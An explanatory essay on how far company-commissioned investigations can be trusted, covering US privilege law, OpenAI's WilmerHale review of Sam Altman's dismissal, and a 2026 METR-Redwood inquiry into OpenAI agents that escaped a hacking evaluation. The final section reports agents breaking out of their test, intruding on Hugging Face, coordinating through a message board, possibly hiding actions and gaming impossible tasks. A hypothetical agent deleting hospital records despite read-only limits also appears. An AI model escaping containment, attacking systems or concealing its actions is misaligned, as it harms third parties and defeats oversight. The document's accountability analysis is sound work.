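# Can company-commissioned investigations credibly establish what went wrong at an AI lab?

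## How a company-commissioned investigation works

A commissioned investigation is an inquiry into a company's conduct by outsiders whom the company or its board hires. Companies commission them after bribery allegations, accounting errors, dangerous product defects, data breaches and disputes among their leaders. The investigator is most often a law firm, which may bring in accountants or engineers to work under it. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now also use these investigations. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, brought in outsiders after its board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and again after a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

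A company-commissioned investigator works under a contract with the company being investigated. By contrast, a court-appointed examiner reports to a US bankruptcy court, and a statutory investigator such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gets its powers from legislation. The company's contract with the investigator and US law on legal privilege largely determine how much outsiders can learn about what went wrong and how much of it they can check.

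### From the trigger to the report

An inquiry by Upjohn, a pharmaceutical manufacturer, is still a good guide to the usual order of events because the U.S. Supreme Court described its steps in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In January 1976, independent accountants auditing a foreign subsidiary found that it had paid foreign officials to win government business. They told Upjohn's general counsel, Gerard Thomas, who consulted outside lawyers and the chairman of the board, and the company decided to investigate. Other investigations start with an employee's complaint, a regulator's letter, a newspaper story or an accident.

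The company next chooses who will investigate. At Upjohn, the general counsel led the work with help from outside counsel. When senior managers may be at fault, the board often gives control of the investigation to a special committee of directors who are meant to be free of the conflict. The committee then picks a law firm, preferably one that has not worked for management.

The firm and its client sign an engagement letter that sets the investigation's scope, meaning the questions, people, systems and dates it may examine. The letter also sets the investigator's access, time, pay and any right to publish. It is a good place to start when judging how much weight to give the findings, but few outsiders ever see it.

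The company then tells staff to stop deleting records, and the firm's investigators copy emails, chat messages, contracts and system logs. At an AI developer, the relevant records would include agent transcripts, which show an AI agent's actions and written reasoning during a task. A private investigator cannot compel anyone to cooperate. Current employees cooperate because their employer instructs them to, but former employees, customers and suppliers can decline.

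Interviews usually follow once the lawyers have documents to ask witnesses about. Upjohn's lawyers first sent all foreign general and area managers a questionnaire under the chairman's signature, with instructions to keep the matter highly confidential and return their answers directly to Thomas. They then interviewed the recipients and about 33 other officers and employees.

During the investigation, the firm briefs the special committee or the board, often orally. The client can use these briefings to widen, narrow or end the inquiry. The firm concludes with a full written report, a written summary or only an oral report. If the report is only oral, the public can read only the company's account of what its lawyers told it. Upjohn chose to disclose early. On March 26, 1976, it filed a preliminary report on the questionable payments with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the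 US markets regulator, and gave a copy to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority.

### Whom the investigators serve

A law firm that runs such an inquiry owes loyalty, competent advice and secrecy to its client, which is the company or its special committee. In *Upjohn* the U.S. Supreme Court quoted the legal profession's ethical code, under which a lawyer must hold the client's confidences and secrets "inviolate". The firm owes no comparable duty to the employees it interviews, the people harmed by the incident, or the public. It must not lie to a court or a regulator on the client's behalf, and a firm that values its reputation has good reason not to sign a false report. But even if the report is true, the client decides whether anyone else reads it.

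In a press release, "independent" usually means only that the firm had no part in the events and few ties to the managers under scrutiny. The board may still have selected the firm, written its questions, heard its provisional findings and kept the sole right to publish. Sometimes the directors on the committee had approved the decisions that the firm is examining.

Regulators who rely on company inquiries ask how they were run. Under a policy statement that lawyers call the Seaboard report (SEC, 2001), SEC staff deciding how much credit an inquiry deserves ask whether management, the full board or a committee of outside directors oversaw it, whether management had previously engaged the law firm, and what limits anyone placed on the scope.

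### What privilege covers

Attorney–client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose to courts or opponents confidential communications it made to get legal advice. The rule is easy to apply to a person who consults a lawyer, but when the client is a company, someone has to decide which employees speak as the client. That was the disputed question in *Upjohn*. The IRS demanded the questionnaires and interview notes, and the company refused. An appeals court held that privilege covered only the "control group", the senior people who would direct the company's response to the legal advice.

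The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the control-group test. It reasoned that middle-level and junior employees can land a company in serious legal trouble, so they often hold the facts that its lawyers need. Under the test, a lawyer could interview those employees without the protection of privilege, or interview only executives and perhaps never find out what happened. The Court declined to set a general rule and relied on the facts of the case. Upjohn's employees had spoken to the company's lawyers about their own duties, at their superiors' direction, and knew that the purpose was to get the company legal advice. Most of this was by design, since Thomas had taken "great care" to build the strongest possible claim to privilege, according to Rothstein in *The Story of Upjohn Co. v. United States*.

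Lawyers now open such interviews with an "Upjohn warning". They tell the employee that they represent only the company, and that the conversation is privileged but the privilege belongs to the company alone. They also explain that the company may give up the privilege and share what the employee says with others, including prosecutors. This is in tension with the Court's reasoning that privilege encourages frankness, because the employee has no control over the privilege. An employee who fears dismissal or prosecution has a clear reason to say little.

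Work-product protection, a separate rule, shields material that lawyers and their agents prepare in anticipation of litigation. It is strongest for a lawyer's own thinking. In *Upjohn*, the Court held that the IRS could not get interview notes that revealed the lawyers' mental processes just by showing that it needed them and could not easily obtain the equivalent. Protection is less certain for technical documents that a company would have wanted even without litigation, and for that reason some courts have refused to protect forensic reports on data breaches.

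Most investigations serve several purposes at once, such as getting legal advice, fixing the problem, disciplining staff and satisfying regulators. The leading decision on such mixed purposes is the D.C. Circuit's *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014). Harry Barko, who had worked for the defence contractor KBR, accused it of inflating costs and accepting kickbacks on military contracts in wartime Iraq. He sought the files of KBR's earlier internal investigation. The trial judge ordered KBR to produce them, reasoning that defence regulations and company policy had required the investigation, so KBR would have conducted it even without wanting legal advice.

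The appeals court overturned the order. It held that privilege applies if obtaining or giving legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation, even where a regulation made the investigation compulsory. KBR could claim privilege even though it had used in-house lawyers and non-lawyers had conducted many of the interviews at those lawyers' direction. The company also did not need to recite "magic words" to its employees about legal advice. If a law required an AI developer to investigate its own incidents but not to hand over the findings, the resulting file could therefore be privileged, at least in courts that follow this test.

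A more recent case supports the same conclusion. KJK's *FirstEnergy and the Future of Privilege* (2025) describes how the Ohio energy company FirstEnergy hired two law firms in 2020 to investigate a bribery scandal. When shareholders sued, a trial court ordered the company to release its investigation files, reasoning that it had begun the inquiries for business advice and later used them for business decisions. The Sixth Circuit reversed that order in October 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2025), an investigation used for business decisions can remain privileged if lawyers direct it and its legal purpose is clear.

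Privilege covers communications, but neither it nor work-product protection extends to facts, a rule Greenwald (2022) calls "axiomatic" in *Privilege Newsletter*. If an engineer tells the company's lawyer that she switched off a safety check, the conversation is privileged, but an opponent in a lawsuit may still ask her under oath whether she did it. Similarly, an existing system log does not become privileged when somebody emails it to the lawyers. Upjohn gave the IRS lists of everyone who had answered the questionnaire or sat for an interview, so the agents knew whom to question.

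The distinction is most useful to people who can legally demand facts, such as a litigant entitled to documents or an agency that can issue subpoenas. Journalists, customers and outside safety researchers have no such power. The lawyers' report may be the only organised account of the incident, and the company may lawfully withhold it from them.

### How a company loses privilege

Waiver is the loss of privilege or protection, usually because the holder disclosed the material to an outsider. Companies have long wanted to show their files to the government while withholding them from everyone else, which lawyers call selective waiver. Its supporters argue that without it, companies will hesitate to cooperate with investigators.

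The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected selective waiver in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012). It held that a party that voluntarily gives privileged documents to the government cannot assert privilege over them against a private opponent. In a dispute over the rights to Superman, Marc Toberoff, a lawyer and business adviser to the character's creators and their heirs, had let federal prosecutors have privileged documents, which D.C. Comics then sought for its own lawsuit. The court regarded selective waiver as a new privilege that Congress had declined to adopt, according to Willamette Law Online's *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012). Nine other federal appeals courts had already rejected selective waiver and only the Eighth Circuit had accepted it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine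 for Privileged Materials* (2012).

Some lawyers hoped to avoid the problem by reporting orally instead of handing over documents, but *SEC v. Herrera* (2017) showed the risk. General Cable Corporation hired the law firm Morgan Lewis in 2012 to advise on accounting errors in Brazil. In October 2013, the firm's lawyers met SEC staff and gave them "oral downloads", or spoken summaries, of 12 witness interviews. According to Cohen & Gresser's *Mom (as Always) Was Right*, the SEC credited this cooperation when it settled with the company for $6.5 million, and the following month it charged two executives of a subsidiary with fraud. The executives' lawyers then demanded the firm's interview notes.

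The magistrate judge ordered the firm to produce the notes on those 12 interviews. NYU's *Oral Downloads of Interview Memoranda to Government Regulators Waive Work Product Protection* reports that the judge saw "little to no substantive distinction", for work-product purposes, between handing over notes and summarising them aloud. The waiver did not extend to notes of other interviews that General Cable's auditor, Deloitte, had seen, because the judge accepted that an auditor shares a common interest with the company, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Oral Downloads of Counsel Interviews Waived Attorney Work Product Protection From Disclosure*. Paul, Weiss' *Recent Decision Finds Waiver Based on Oral Downloads to the SEC* compares the ruling with an earlier one, *SEC v. Vitesse Semiconductor* (2011), in which Judge Jed Rakoff wrote that protection would probably survive if lawyers gave regulators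 only general impressions, without going witness by witness.

These rules give companies a reason not to publish, even when they have nothing shameful to hide. A company that releases its lawyers' full report also hands it to everyone who might sue, and perhaps gives them an argument for obtaining the notes behind it. Merely mentioning the investigation is much safer. In a second KBR ruling, the D.C. Circuit made it harder to argue that any reference to an investigation during litigation waives privilege, according to Cadwalader's *DC Circuit Upholds Attorney-Client Privilege Again* (2015). Honest and dishonest companies get much the same legal advice, so silence about the details is weak evidence of guilt and a short favourable announcement is weak evidence of innocence.

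### Why companies commission them, and the case in favour

One strong motive for commissioning an investigation is cooperation credit, the leniency that prosecutors offer to a company that helps them. Under the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, a company earns credit by promptly disclosing the relevant facts, including the identity of everyone involved in the misconduct, whatever their rank. To receive credit, the company must supply the facts its lawyers learned in interviews, but it need not hand over their interview notes, and prosecutors may not ask it to waive privilege.

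In March 2026 the Department of Justice made the rewards for cooperation more definite by adopting a single policy for all corporate criminal cases except antitrust. Prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses misconduct, cooperates and fixes the problem, unless certain aggravating circumstances apply. A company that narrowly misses these conditions can still get a penalty reduction of 50% to 75%, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Department of Justice Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement*. The policy also calls for an analysis of root causes, the underlying conditions without which an incident would not have happened, as opposed to the event that triggered it.

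Cooperating with prosecutors conflicts with keeping the investigation secret. Prosecutors want "attribution of facts to specific sources, rather than a general narrative", but General Cable's lawyers lost their protection in *Herrera* by giving a witness-by-witness account. Companies manage the conflict with carefully worded presentations that give the government names and events but reveal as little as possible of what any one witness told the lawyers. These presentations take skill to prepare, and they do not produce a document suited to the public.

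Credit from prosecutors matters only where there may have been a crime, and many AI incidents will involve none, but companies have other reasons to investigate. Directors owe duties to shareholders and risk being sued themselves if they ignore a serious warning. Once litigation looks likely, the company's lawyers need to know what happened before its opponents do. Announcing an outside investigation also protects the company's reputation for a time with customers, staff and the press, whatever the investigators later find.

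There is still a serious case for these inquiries, starting with their speed. In the matter behind the Seaboard report, a company's internal auditors completed a preliminary review within a week of the first sign that a subsidiary's controller had falsified the books. The board authorised an outside law firm to investigate thoroughly. Four days later the company dismissed the controller and two supervisors, and the next day it told the public and the SEC that it would restate its accounts. The company also gave the SEC its interview notes and transcripts, and the SEC took no action against it. The SEC argued that such conduct saves the government and shareholders large amounts of money.

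Investigators invited in by the company also have better access, because its staff can guide them from the start. The Department of Justice acknowledges that outsiders struggle to work out who did what inside a large organisation, where teams share authority, records are scattered across offices and countries, and people who know what happened have often left. The *Upjohn* argument about candour also has some force despite the warning, because a company that feared every interview note would reach its opponents might prefer not to ask questions at all.

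However, the Department tells prosecutors to compare what a company provides with their own investigation and to watch for accounts that minimise or exaggerate anyone's role. They can do this because they can issue subpoenas and threaten charges. The public can check almost nothing, so prosecutors' willingness to use commissioned investigations is a poor guide to whether the public should believe one.

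### Five tests of a commissioned investigation

An investigation's report can be accurate and still mislead if its scope is too narrow. In a hypothetical case, an AI developer's coding agent deletes a hospital's appointment records on May 3. The board hires a respected law firm and asks whether any employee broke the company's deployment policy between April 1 and May 3. The firm reads every message from those weeks, interviews twenty people and correctly finds that nobody did. But in February, two engineers had warned that the agent sometimes ignored read-only permissions, and a manager had postponed the repair, as the policy allowed. That unrepaired fault is the root cause, but it is outside the investigation's scope because the warning and the postponement came before April and broke no policy. The company then announces that an independent investigation found no breach of policy. The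 announcement is true, but most readers will conclude from it that nobody could have prevented the loss.

A narrow scope is not proof of bad faith. Archived guidance from the Department of Justice asked companies for investigations "thorough but tailored to the scope of the wrongdoing", and an inquiry into everything would never end. The difficulty is that the client draws the boundary before anyone knows where the cause lies. Five tests help to show how far a particular investigation deserves belief:

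1. Who chooses and pays the investigator? Directors with no stake in the outcome are better placed to choose than the managers under scrutiny, and a firm with no earlier work for those managers is better than their regular counsel. The company nearly always pays.
2. Who sets the scope, and can the investigator widen it when the evidence leads elsewhere?
3. What evidence can the investigator reach? Original records are worth more than a selection that the company prepared, and former employees may know things that current ones will not say. At an AI developer the list should include complete agent transcripts and, ideally, the chance to run the same model again under the same conditions.
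4. Who controls publication? The investigator may have a right to publish, or the company may release the report in full, with redactions (passages removed before publication), as a summary or not at all. A summary by the investigator is worth more than a paraphrase by the company's press office.
5. Does the investigator have the technical skill to find the cause? Lawyers are good at establishing who knew what and when. Establishing why a model took a particular action is a different craft.

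The Seaboard questions cover the first two tests closely, including whether the company gave the SEC a "thorough and probing written report". They don't cover technical skill, probably because the SEC was thinking of falsified accounts, which accountants already knew how to examine. No comparable profession has long experience investigating AI agents.

Strength on one test cannot always make up for weakness on another, so the tests do not add up to a score. The firm in the hospital case could have had perfect access and complete freedom from management and still missed the February warning. Publication affects how well outsiders can apply the other four tests, because someone who cannot read the report, or at least the engagement terms, has little way to judge how the investigation did on them.

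## OpenAI and WilmerHale: the review of Sam Altman's dismissal, 2023–2024

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that then controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. It also removed Altman and its chair, co-founder Greg Brockman, from the board, and Brockman quit in protest. The directors gave almost no further explanation, even to Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the company. Employees and investors pressed for Altman's return, and on November 21 OpenAI decided to rehire both men. Most of the old directors left, including Helen Toner of Georgetown University, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Altman returned to what Fortune (2023) called "a more favorable board". Bret Taylor, who had chaired Twitter's board, joined as chair, former US Treasury Secretary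 Larry Summers joined as a member, and Quora founder Adam D'Angelo stayed on.

The directors who had accused Altman made an investigation a condition of leaving the board. The new board set up a special committee under Taylor and Summers. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023), the two men interviewed several law firms and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, partners at WilmerHale, a large US firm known for crisis work. The committee hired the firm on December 8, three weeks after the dismissal.

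### What the committee published

On March 8, 2024, OpenAI announced that WilmerHale had finished its review. The firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. In the same announcement, OpenAI returned Altman to the board, named three new directors and promised governance changes such as a whistleblower hotline. The announcement ended with a summary of the findings, about 400 words long, which the special committee released without the signature of any WilmerHale lawyer.

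Most of the summary is about the old board. According to the committee, WilmerHale found that the directors expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. They acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm attributed their decision to a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust". It ruled out concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, and its statements to investors, customers and business partners as causes. The committee reported only one conclusion about Altman's own behaviour, that it "did not mandate removal".

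In a finding that favoured the old board, WilmerHale concluded that the directors' public statement of November 17 accurately gave their reasons for dismissing Altman. The stated reason was a lack of candour, so the firm evidently accepted that the directors were not hiding some other motive. The committee did not publish a conclusion on whether Altman had in fact been candid. The list of rejected causes covers statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not statements to the board, which were the ones the directors had complained about.

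The sentence on product safety also needs careful reading. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that Altman had not told the board before launching ChatGPT, had concealed his ownership of OpenAI's Startup Fund, and had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes (Fortune, 2024). The last accusation concerns both honesty and safety. So does an episode The New Yorker later reported, in which Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Altman did not mention it during many hours of briefing the board, and McCauley heard about it from an employee as she left the meeting. A director troubled by this could truthfully tell an investigator that her concern was Altman's candour rather than the safety of a product. The investigator could record her answer accurately and still leave the public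 believing that safety had nothing to do with the dismissal.

OpenAI's board encouraged that belief. Later that month, after Toner and McCauley had written about the company in The Economist, Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) describes how they cited the review to dispute that safety concerns had made the dismissal necessary. But the published finding was about the old directors' motives, not whether the facts about safety would have justified dismissing Altman. Taylor and Summers also wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact with the company, but this is weak evidence of how he had treated their predecessors.

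The committee disclosed no documents, witness accounts or specific allegations. Fortune (2024) noted on the day of the announcement that OpenAI did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. OpenAI also did not explain what standard WilmerHale applied to Altman's conduct, and the review's conclusion depends heavily on that standard.

### Two readings of "did not mandate removal"

Many readers took the phrase as an acquittal. The Japan Times (2024) reported that Altman "was cleared of any wrongdoing that would have mandated being fired". These readers understood that the lawyers had examined the accusations and found them too weak or minor to justify dismissing a chief executive.

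On a narrower reading, "mandate" means "require". A board can usually dismiss a chief executive because it has lost confidence in him, but very little short of fraud or a serious crime obliges it to. Altman could have misled the directors many times, and WilmerHale could still have reported truthfully that his conduct did not require them to remove him.

The wording favours the narrower reading. In the first half of the same sentence, the committee reported that the old board had "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman. Together, the two halves mean that the directors were free either to dismiss him or to keep him. The committee also announced no finding that the accusations were false, though one would have helped OpenAI a great deal. That omission is suggestive, but it may reflect only legal caution, since a cautious lawyer would advise against publicly calling former directors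 wrong.

The best evidence for the generous reading is that people who knew more than the public supported Altman. Taylor and Summers expressed full confidence in him after hearing WilmerHale's conclusions. D'Angelo, who had sat on the board that dismissed Altman, joined the unanimous decision to back him, although OpenAI did not say whether D'Angelo had heard the firm's briefings.

The choice of standard was especially important because Altman's critics alleged a pattern of behaviour rather than a single grave offence. Toner said Altman could produce an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each incident, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2024). Before the dismissal, Sutskever had compiled memos for his fellow directors making the case against Altman. Andrew Marantz, who investigated the memos for The New Yorker, said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they contained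 no smoking gun, but an accumulation of small episodes that persuaded Sutskever that Altman could not be trusted with such powerful technology.

If a law firm examined thirty such episodes and asked whether each one required the board to act, it could answer no every time, even if all of them happened as alleged. It might well answer yes if it asked instead whether a reasonable board could lose trust in someone after all thirty. The committee did not disclose which question WilmerHale asked.

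### The report that nobody wrote

Lawyers were already wondering in December 2023 whether WilmerHale would produce a written report. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023), Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, said that companies generally gain nothing by publicising the findings of an internal investigation. James Park, a law professor at UCLA, thought OpenAI might be an exception, because regulators were examining its partnership with Microsoft and secrecy could look like guilt. Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, said the inquiry felt "more like a showpiece" to reassure investors and staff. He said this less than two weeks after WilmerHale was engaged, so his remark was a guess about motive and is not evidence about the work. WilmerHale declined to comment.

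Some coverage in March 2024 implied that a report existed. The Japan Times attributed the findings to "a report based on a monthslong investigation", and the legal news service Law360 ran the headline *OpenAI Details WilmerHale Report As Altman Rejoins Board*. OpenAI's announcement contains no such claim. The committee referred to a review, a record, findings and several briefings by the firm. Still, a reader who saw the words "summary of findings" could reasonably have assumed that there was a full report, because a summary is usually of something longer.

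Two years later, a New Yorker article by Marantz and Ronan Farrow contradicted that assumption. The reporters had spent a year and a half on the article, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) covered on April 6, and had interviewed more than 100 people. In an interview, The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that WilmerHale "kept it out of writing" and that he and Marantz had confirmed that the firm delivered its findings only in oral briefings. By contrast, he said, the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom led to published reports of hundreds of pages. Many legal experts told him that the lack of a written report was extraordinary, and many people at OpenAI found it shocking. Some insiders felt that the company had covered things up or deliberately avoided documenting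 them.

In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws a harsher conclusion from the article. He says the inquiry dealt only with narrow claims of possible criminality and aimed to acquit Altman, which, if true, would fit the narrow reading of "mandate" well. But he is a severe critic of Altman who calls the investigation "mostly fake", and his paraphrase deserves less weight than Farrow's direct statement about the missing report.

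Farrow and Marantz asked Altman whether anyone had received the briefings besides Taylor and Summers, the two directors who oversaw the review. He said he believed that everyone who joined the board after his reinstatement had. A person with direct knowledge told the reporters that this was "an absolute, outright lie", while Farrow allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. Neither side disputed that the briefings were oral. The disagreement matters because OpenAI added three directors on the day it announced the results. If they did not hear from WilmerHale, they had to rely on what Taylor and Summers told them.

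Companies have ordinary reasons to avoid a written report, since opponents could subpoena it and employees could leak it. Farrow mentioned section 220 of Delaware's corporate law, which lets shareholders demand to inspect certain company records. If OpenAI sells shares to the public, new shareholders could use that law to seek the material behind the review, and an oral report would leave them fewer records to inspect.

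However, the lack of a written report hurts the company as well as the public. A board that keeps a written report secret can still consult it years later, when a new accusation resembles an old one. OpenAI's later directors have to depend on notes and memories. Summers, one of the two men who led the committee, is no longer a colleague they can ask, because he left the board in November 2025 for reasons unrelated to the review (Fortune, 2025).

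### What the jury could hear in *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued Altman and the company, claiming that OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments to him by pursuing profit. Before the trial, he asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude WilmerHale's investigation and findings. She ruled on his request on March 25, 2026, in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

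Musk argued that the evidence would unfairly prejudice the jury and that it contained hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof that they are true. He also objected to "selective privilege disclosures". The order does not explain the phrase, but this is a common complaint about commissioned investigations. A company announces its lawyers' favourable conclusion, then uses privilege to withhold the interviews and analysis that might undermine it, so its opponent has to respond to the conclusion without being able to test it.

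The judge granted most of what Musk wanted. She barred defence witnesses from testifying that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied, but she allowed testimony that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about Altman's dismissal, a fact she considered neither surprising nor controversial. She also saw no basis for admitting five exhibits, which included draft board resolutions, the press release announcing the results and emails about the media coverage.

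She reasoned that OpenAI could not strengthen its case by referring to the investigation's "scope or nature" without "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". If a witness told the jury that the inquiry was thorough and independent, Musk's lawyers would, in fairness, have to be allowed to challenge both points. They would ask who picked the firm, which accusations it examined and what the old directors had told it. OpenAI would claim privilege over many of the answers, and the judge would have to rule on each claim. The jurors would spend their time assessing WilmerHale's investigation instead of deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable purpose.

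Gonzalez Rogers was not judging the quality of WilmerHale's work. In the same order, she excluded the decisions of the California and Delaware attorneys general not to object to OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit public benefit corporation, without suggesting that either office had done poor work. She again refused to hold a mini-trial, and pointed out that the lawyers could not cross-examine anyone about the decisions because nobody from either office was due to testify. But she allowed Toner's testimony about the article in The Economist because Toner had co-written it.

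The judge therefore left open whether WilmerHale got the facts right, whether it was independent and whether OpenAI had waived privilege over the investigation. The order also does little to settle whether a written report exists. None of the five exhibits was a WilmerHale report, which is consistent with The New Yorker's account, but OpenAI could have withheld a report as privileged. Since 2024, OpenAI had been free to tell the public that WilmerHale's review was extensive, even though nobody outside the company could question the firm about it. The judge would not let OpenAI make that claim to a jury under the same conditions.

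### Applying the five tests

Taylor and Summers, the directors who chose WilmerHale, had some independence from Altman. They had played no part in his dismissal and did not work for him, and they have said that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, asked them to serve. But they joined the board under the settlement that brought Altman back, and he had already been rehired when they hired WilmerHale. A damning report would have forced them to consider dismissing him again, and perhaps to face a second revolt by staff and investors. Even directors with no loyalty to Altman had good reason to hope for findings that let them avoid this. OpenAI also did not state in its announcement whether WilmerHale had previously worked for the company or for Altman.

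The evidence about the review's scope conflicts. According to the committee, WilmerHale examined issues raised with the old board and "additional issues" it identified itself, which suggests that it could follow the evidence. This is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's description of an inquiry confined to possible crimes. The engagement letter would probably settle the question, but OpenAI has not published it.

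The review's main strength seems to be its access to evidence. The investigators had a large set of documents and could question people on both sides of the dispute, including Toner and McCauley. But the committee said only that "many" employees had cooperated, and the number of documents is not enough to establish whether the important ones were included. Mowshowitz notes that Sutskever sent his memos, about seventy pages of Slack messages, as disappearing messages because he feared Altman. The committee did not say whether WilmerHale obtained them.

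Technical skill mattered less here than it would after an AI agent caused damage, because the central dispute was about what Altman told his directors, and former prosecutors know how to investigate that. The committee named no technical adviser, though the investigators would have needed expert help with an episode like the release in India, where the seriousness of the omission depends on what the skipped safety review was meant to catch.

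The review did worst on publication. Outsiders received a short account written on OpenAI's behalf, with no underlying report, and could not learn what standard the lawyers had used. That has made it difficult for OpenAI to settle the matter, even internally. In 2026 some of the company's directors told Farrow and Marantz that continuing doubts about the review's integrity could create, in the words of one, "a need for another investigation".

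## OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research: the Hugging Face incident, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on July 20 and told the public the next day.

OpenAI's staff carried out the main investigation, and CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, assisted OpenAI's outside lawyers. OpenAI also invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, to study how the agents had behaved. METR brought in a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI and METR each published a report on August 26. Outsiders could read 91 pages by named investigators, who also described the terms they had worked under, whereas WilmerHale's review of Altman's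 dismissal had given outsiders about 400 unsigned words.

### The engagement terms

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the engagement in general language. Readers of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) therefore know much of what an engagement letter normally keeps private. The two sides reached agreement on July 29. Three people did the work: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They had seven questions to answer:

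1. Which models took part in the attack, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What were the agents' key actions, in order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did separate agents collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test that the agents were taking contribute to their behaviour?

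The first six questions closely resemble ones that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, which was a fair question, although OpenAI had an interest in the answer because a faulty test is a more comfortable explanation than a faulty model. METR concluded that the test had contributed. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the way the instructions require, and agents given impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass.

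OpenAI also set the dates, June 26 to July 13. It told METR that it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to an internal system that day, and July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. Hugging Face's report that it cut off access on July 13 supports the end date, and the transcripts METR read were consistent with that report. METR could not check the reason for the start date because earlier events were out of scope. Nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from July 7 or later, so in practice it studied one week in detail.

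The investigators were originally due to spend two days working at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI later extended this to six. By the end, they had about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the improvised message board the agents had used to communicate. They had also spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI decided whether to supply it.

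METR took no payment, as is its standard policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts, worth roughly $400,000 at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The benefit was large, but METR used it to study OpenAI's incident, so it gave the investigators little reason to please the company. Their dependence on OpenAI for processing speed mattered more. OpenAI at first let them process 40 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute, and raised the limit to 400 million by the last visit. Without that capacity, three people could not have analysed over a thousand very long transcripts in six days.

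OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general description of the terms. It allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' written reasoning, although METR's private report to the company contained more than a hundred. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model, citing intellectual property.

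METR stated on the first page that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing "important to our conclusions". Readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, but this is still better than a redacted report with no such statement. OpenAI's feedback also led METR to correct errors and change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. These changes are harder to assess than marked redactions because readers can't see where they were made.

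### How two days became six

The investigators arrived on the evening of July 29 and left on the night of July 31. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board. At their request, OpenAI provided about 200 more transcripts and the full copy of the board, which reached them late on the final day. In the draft they submitted on August 1, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they did not know how OpenAI had assembled the data or how much was missing.

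On August 3, METR sent OpenAI a proposal for broader datasets, but offered to proceed without them if the report could state plainly that the evidence was incomplete. OpenAI chose that option, saying it would need substantial extra time to collect everything METR had asked for. It invited the investigators back on August 5 and 6 to continue working with the data they had.

During the second visit, the investigators estimated how much relevant activity was missing from their transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agents behind only three. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that METR's transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant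 activity. OpenAI had selected those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the estimate implies that this search missed most of the relevant activity.

OpenAI invited the investigators back again for August 15 and 16 and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the earlier set. These were chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. When METR repeated its test on the combined set, it found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and identified a likely author for six more. METR concluded that it now had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board for the week of the attack.

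Comparing two sets of records of the same events is useful when the company under investigation controls the evidence. METR could use one set to find gaps in the other without relying on OpenAI's assurance that the selection was fair. The check was weaker here because both sets came from OpenAI. Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, since they had gained enough access to OpenAI's systems by then to make this feasible. METR thought material changes unlikely but could not rule them out.

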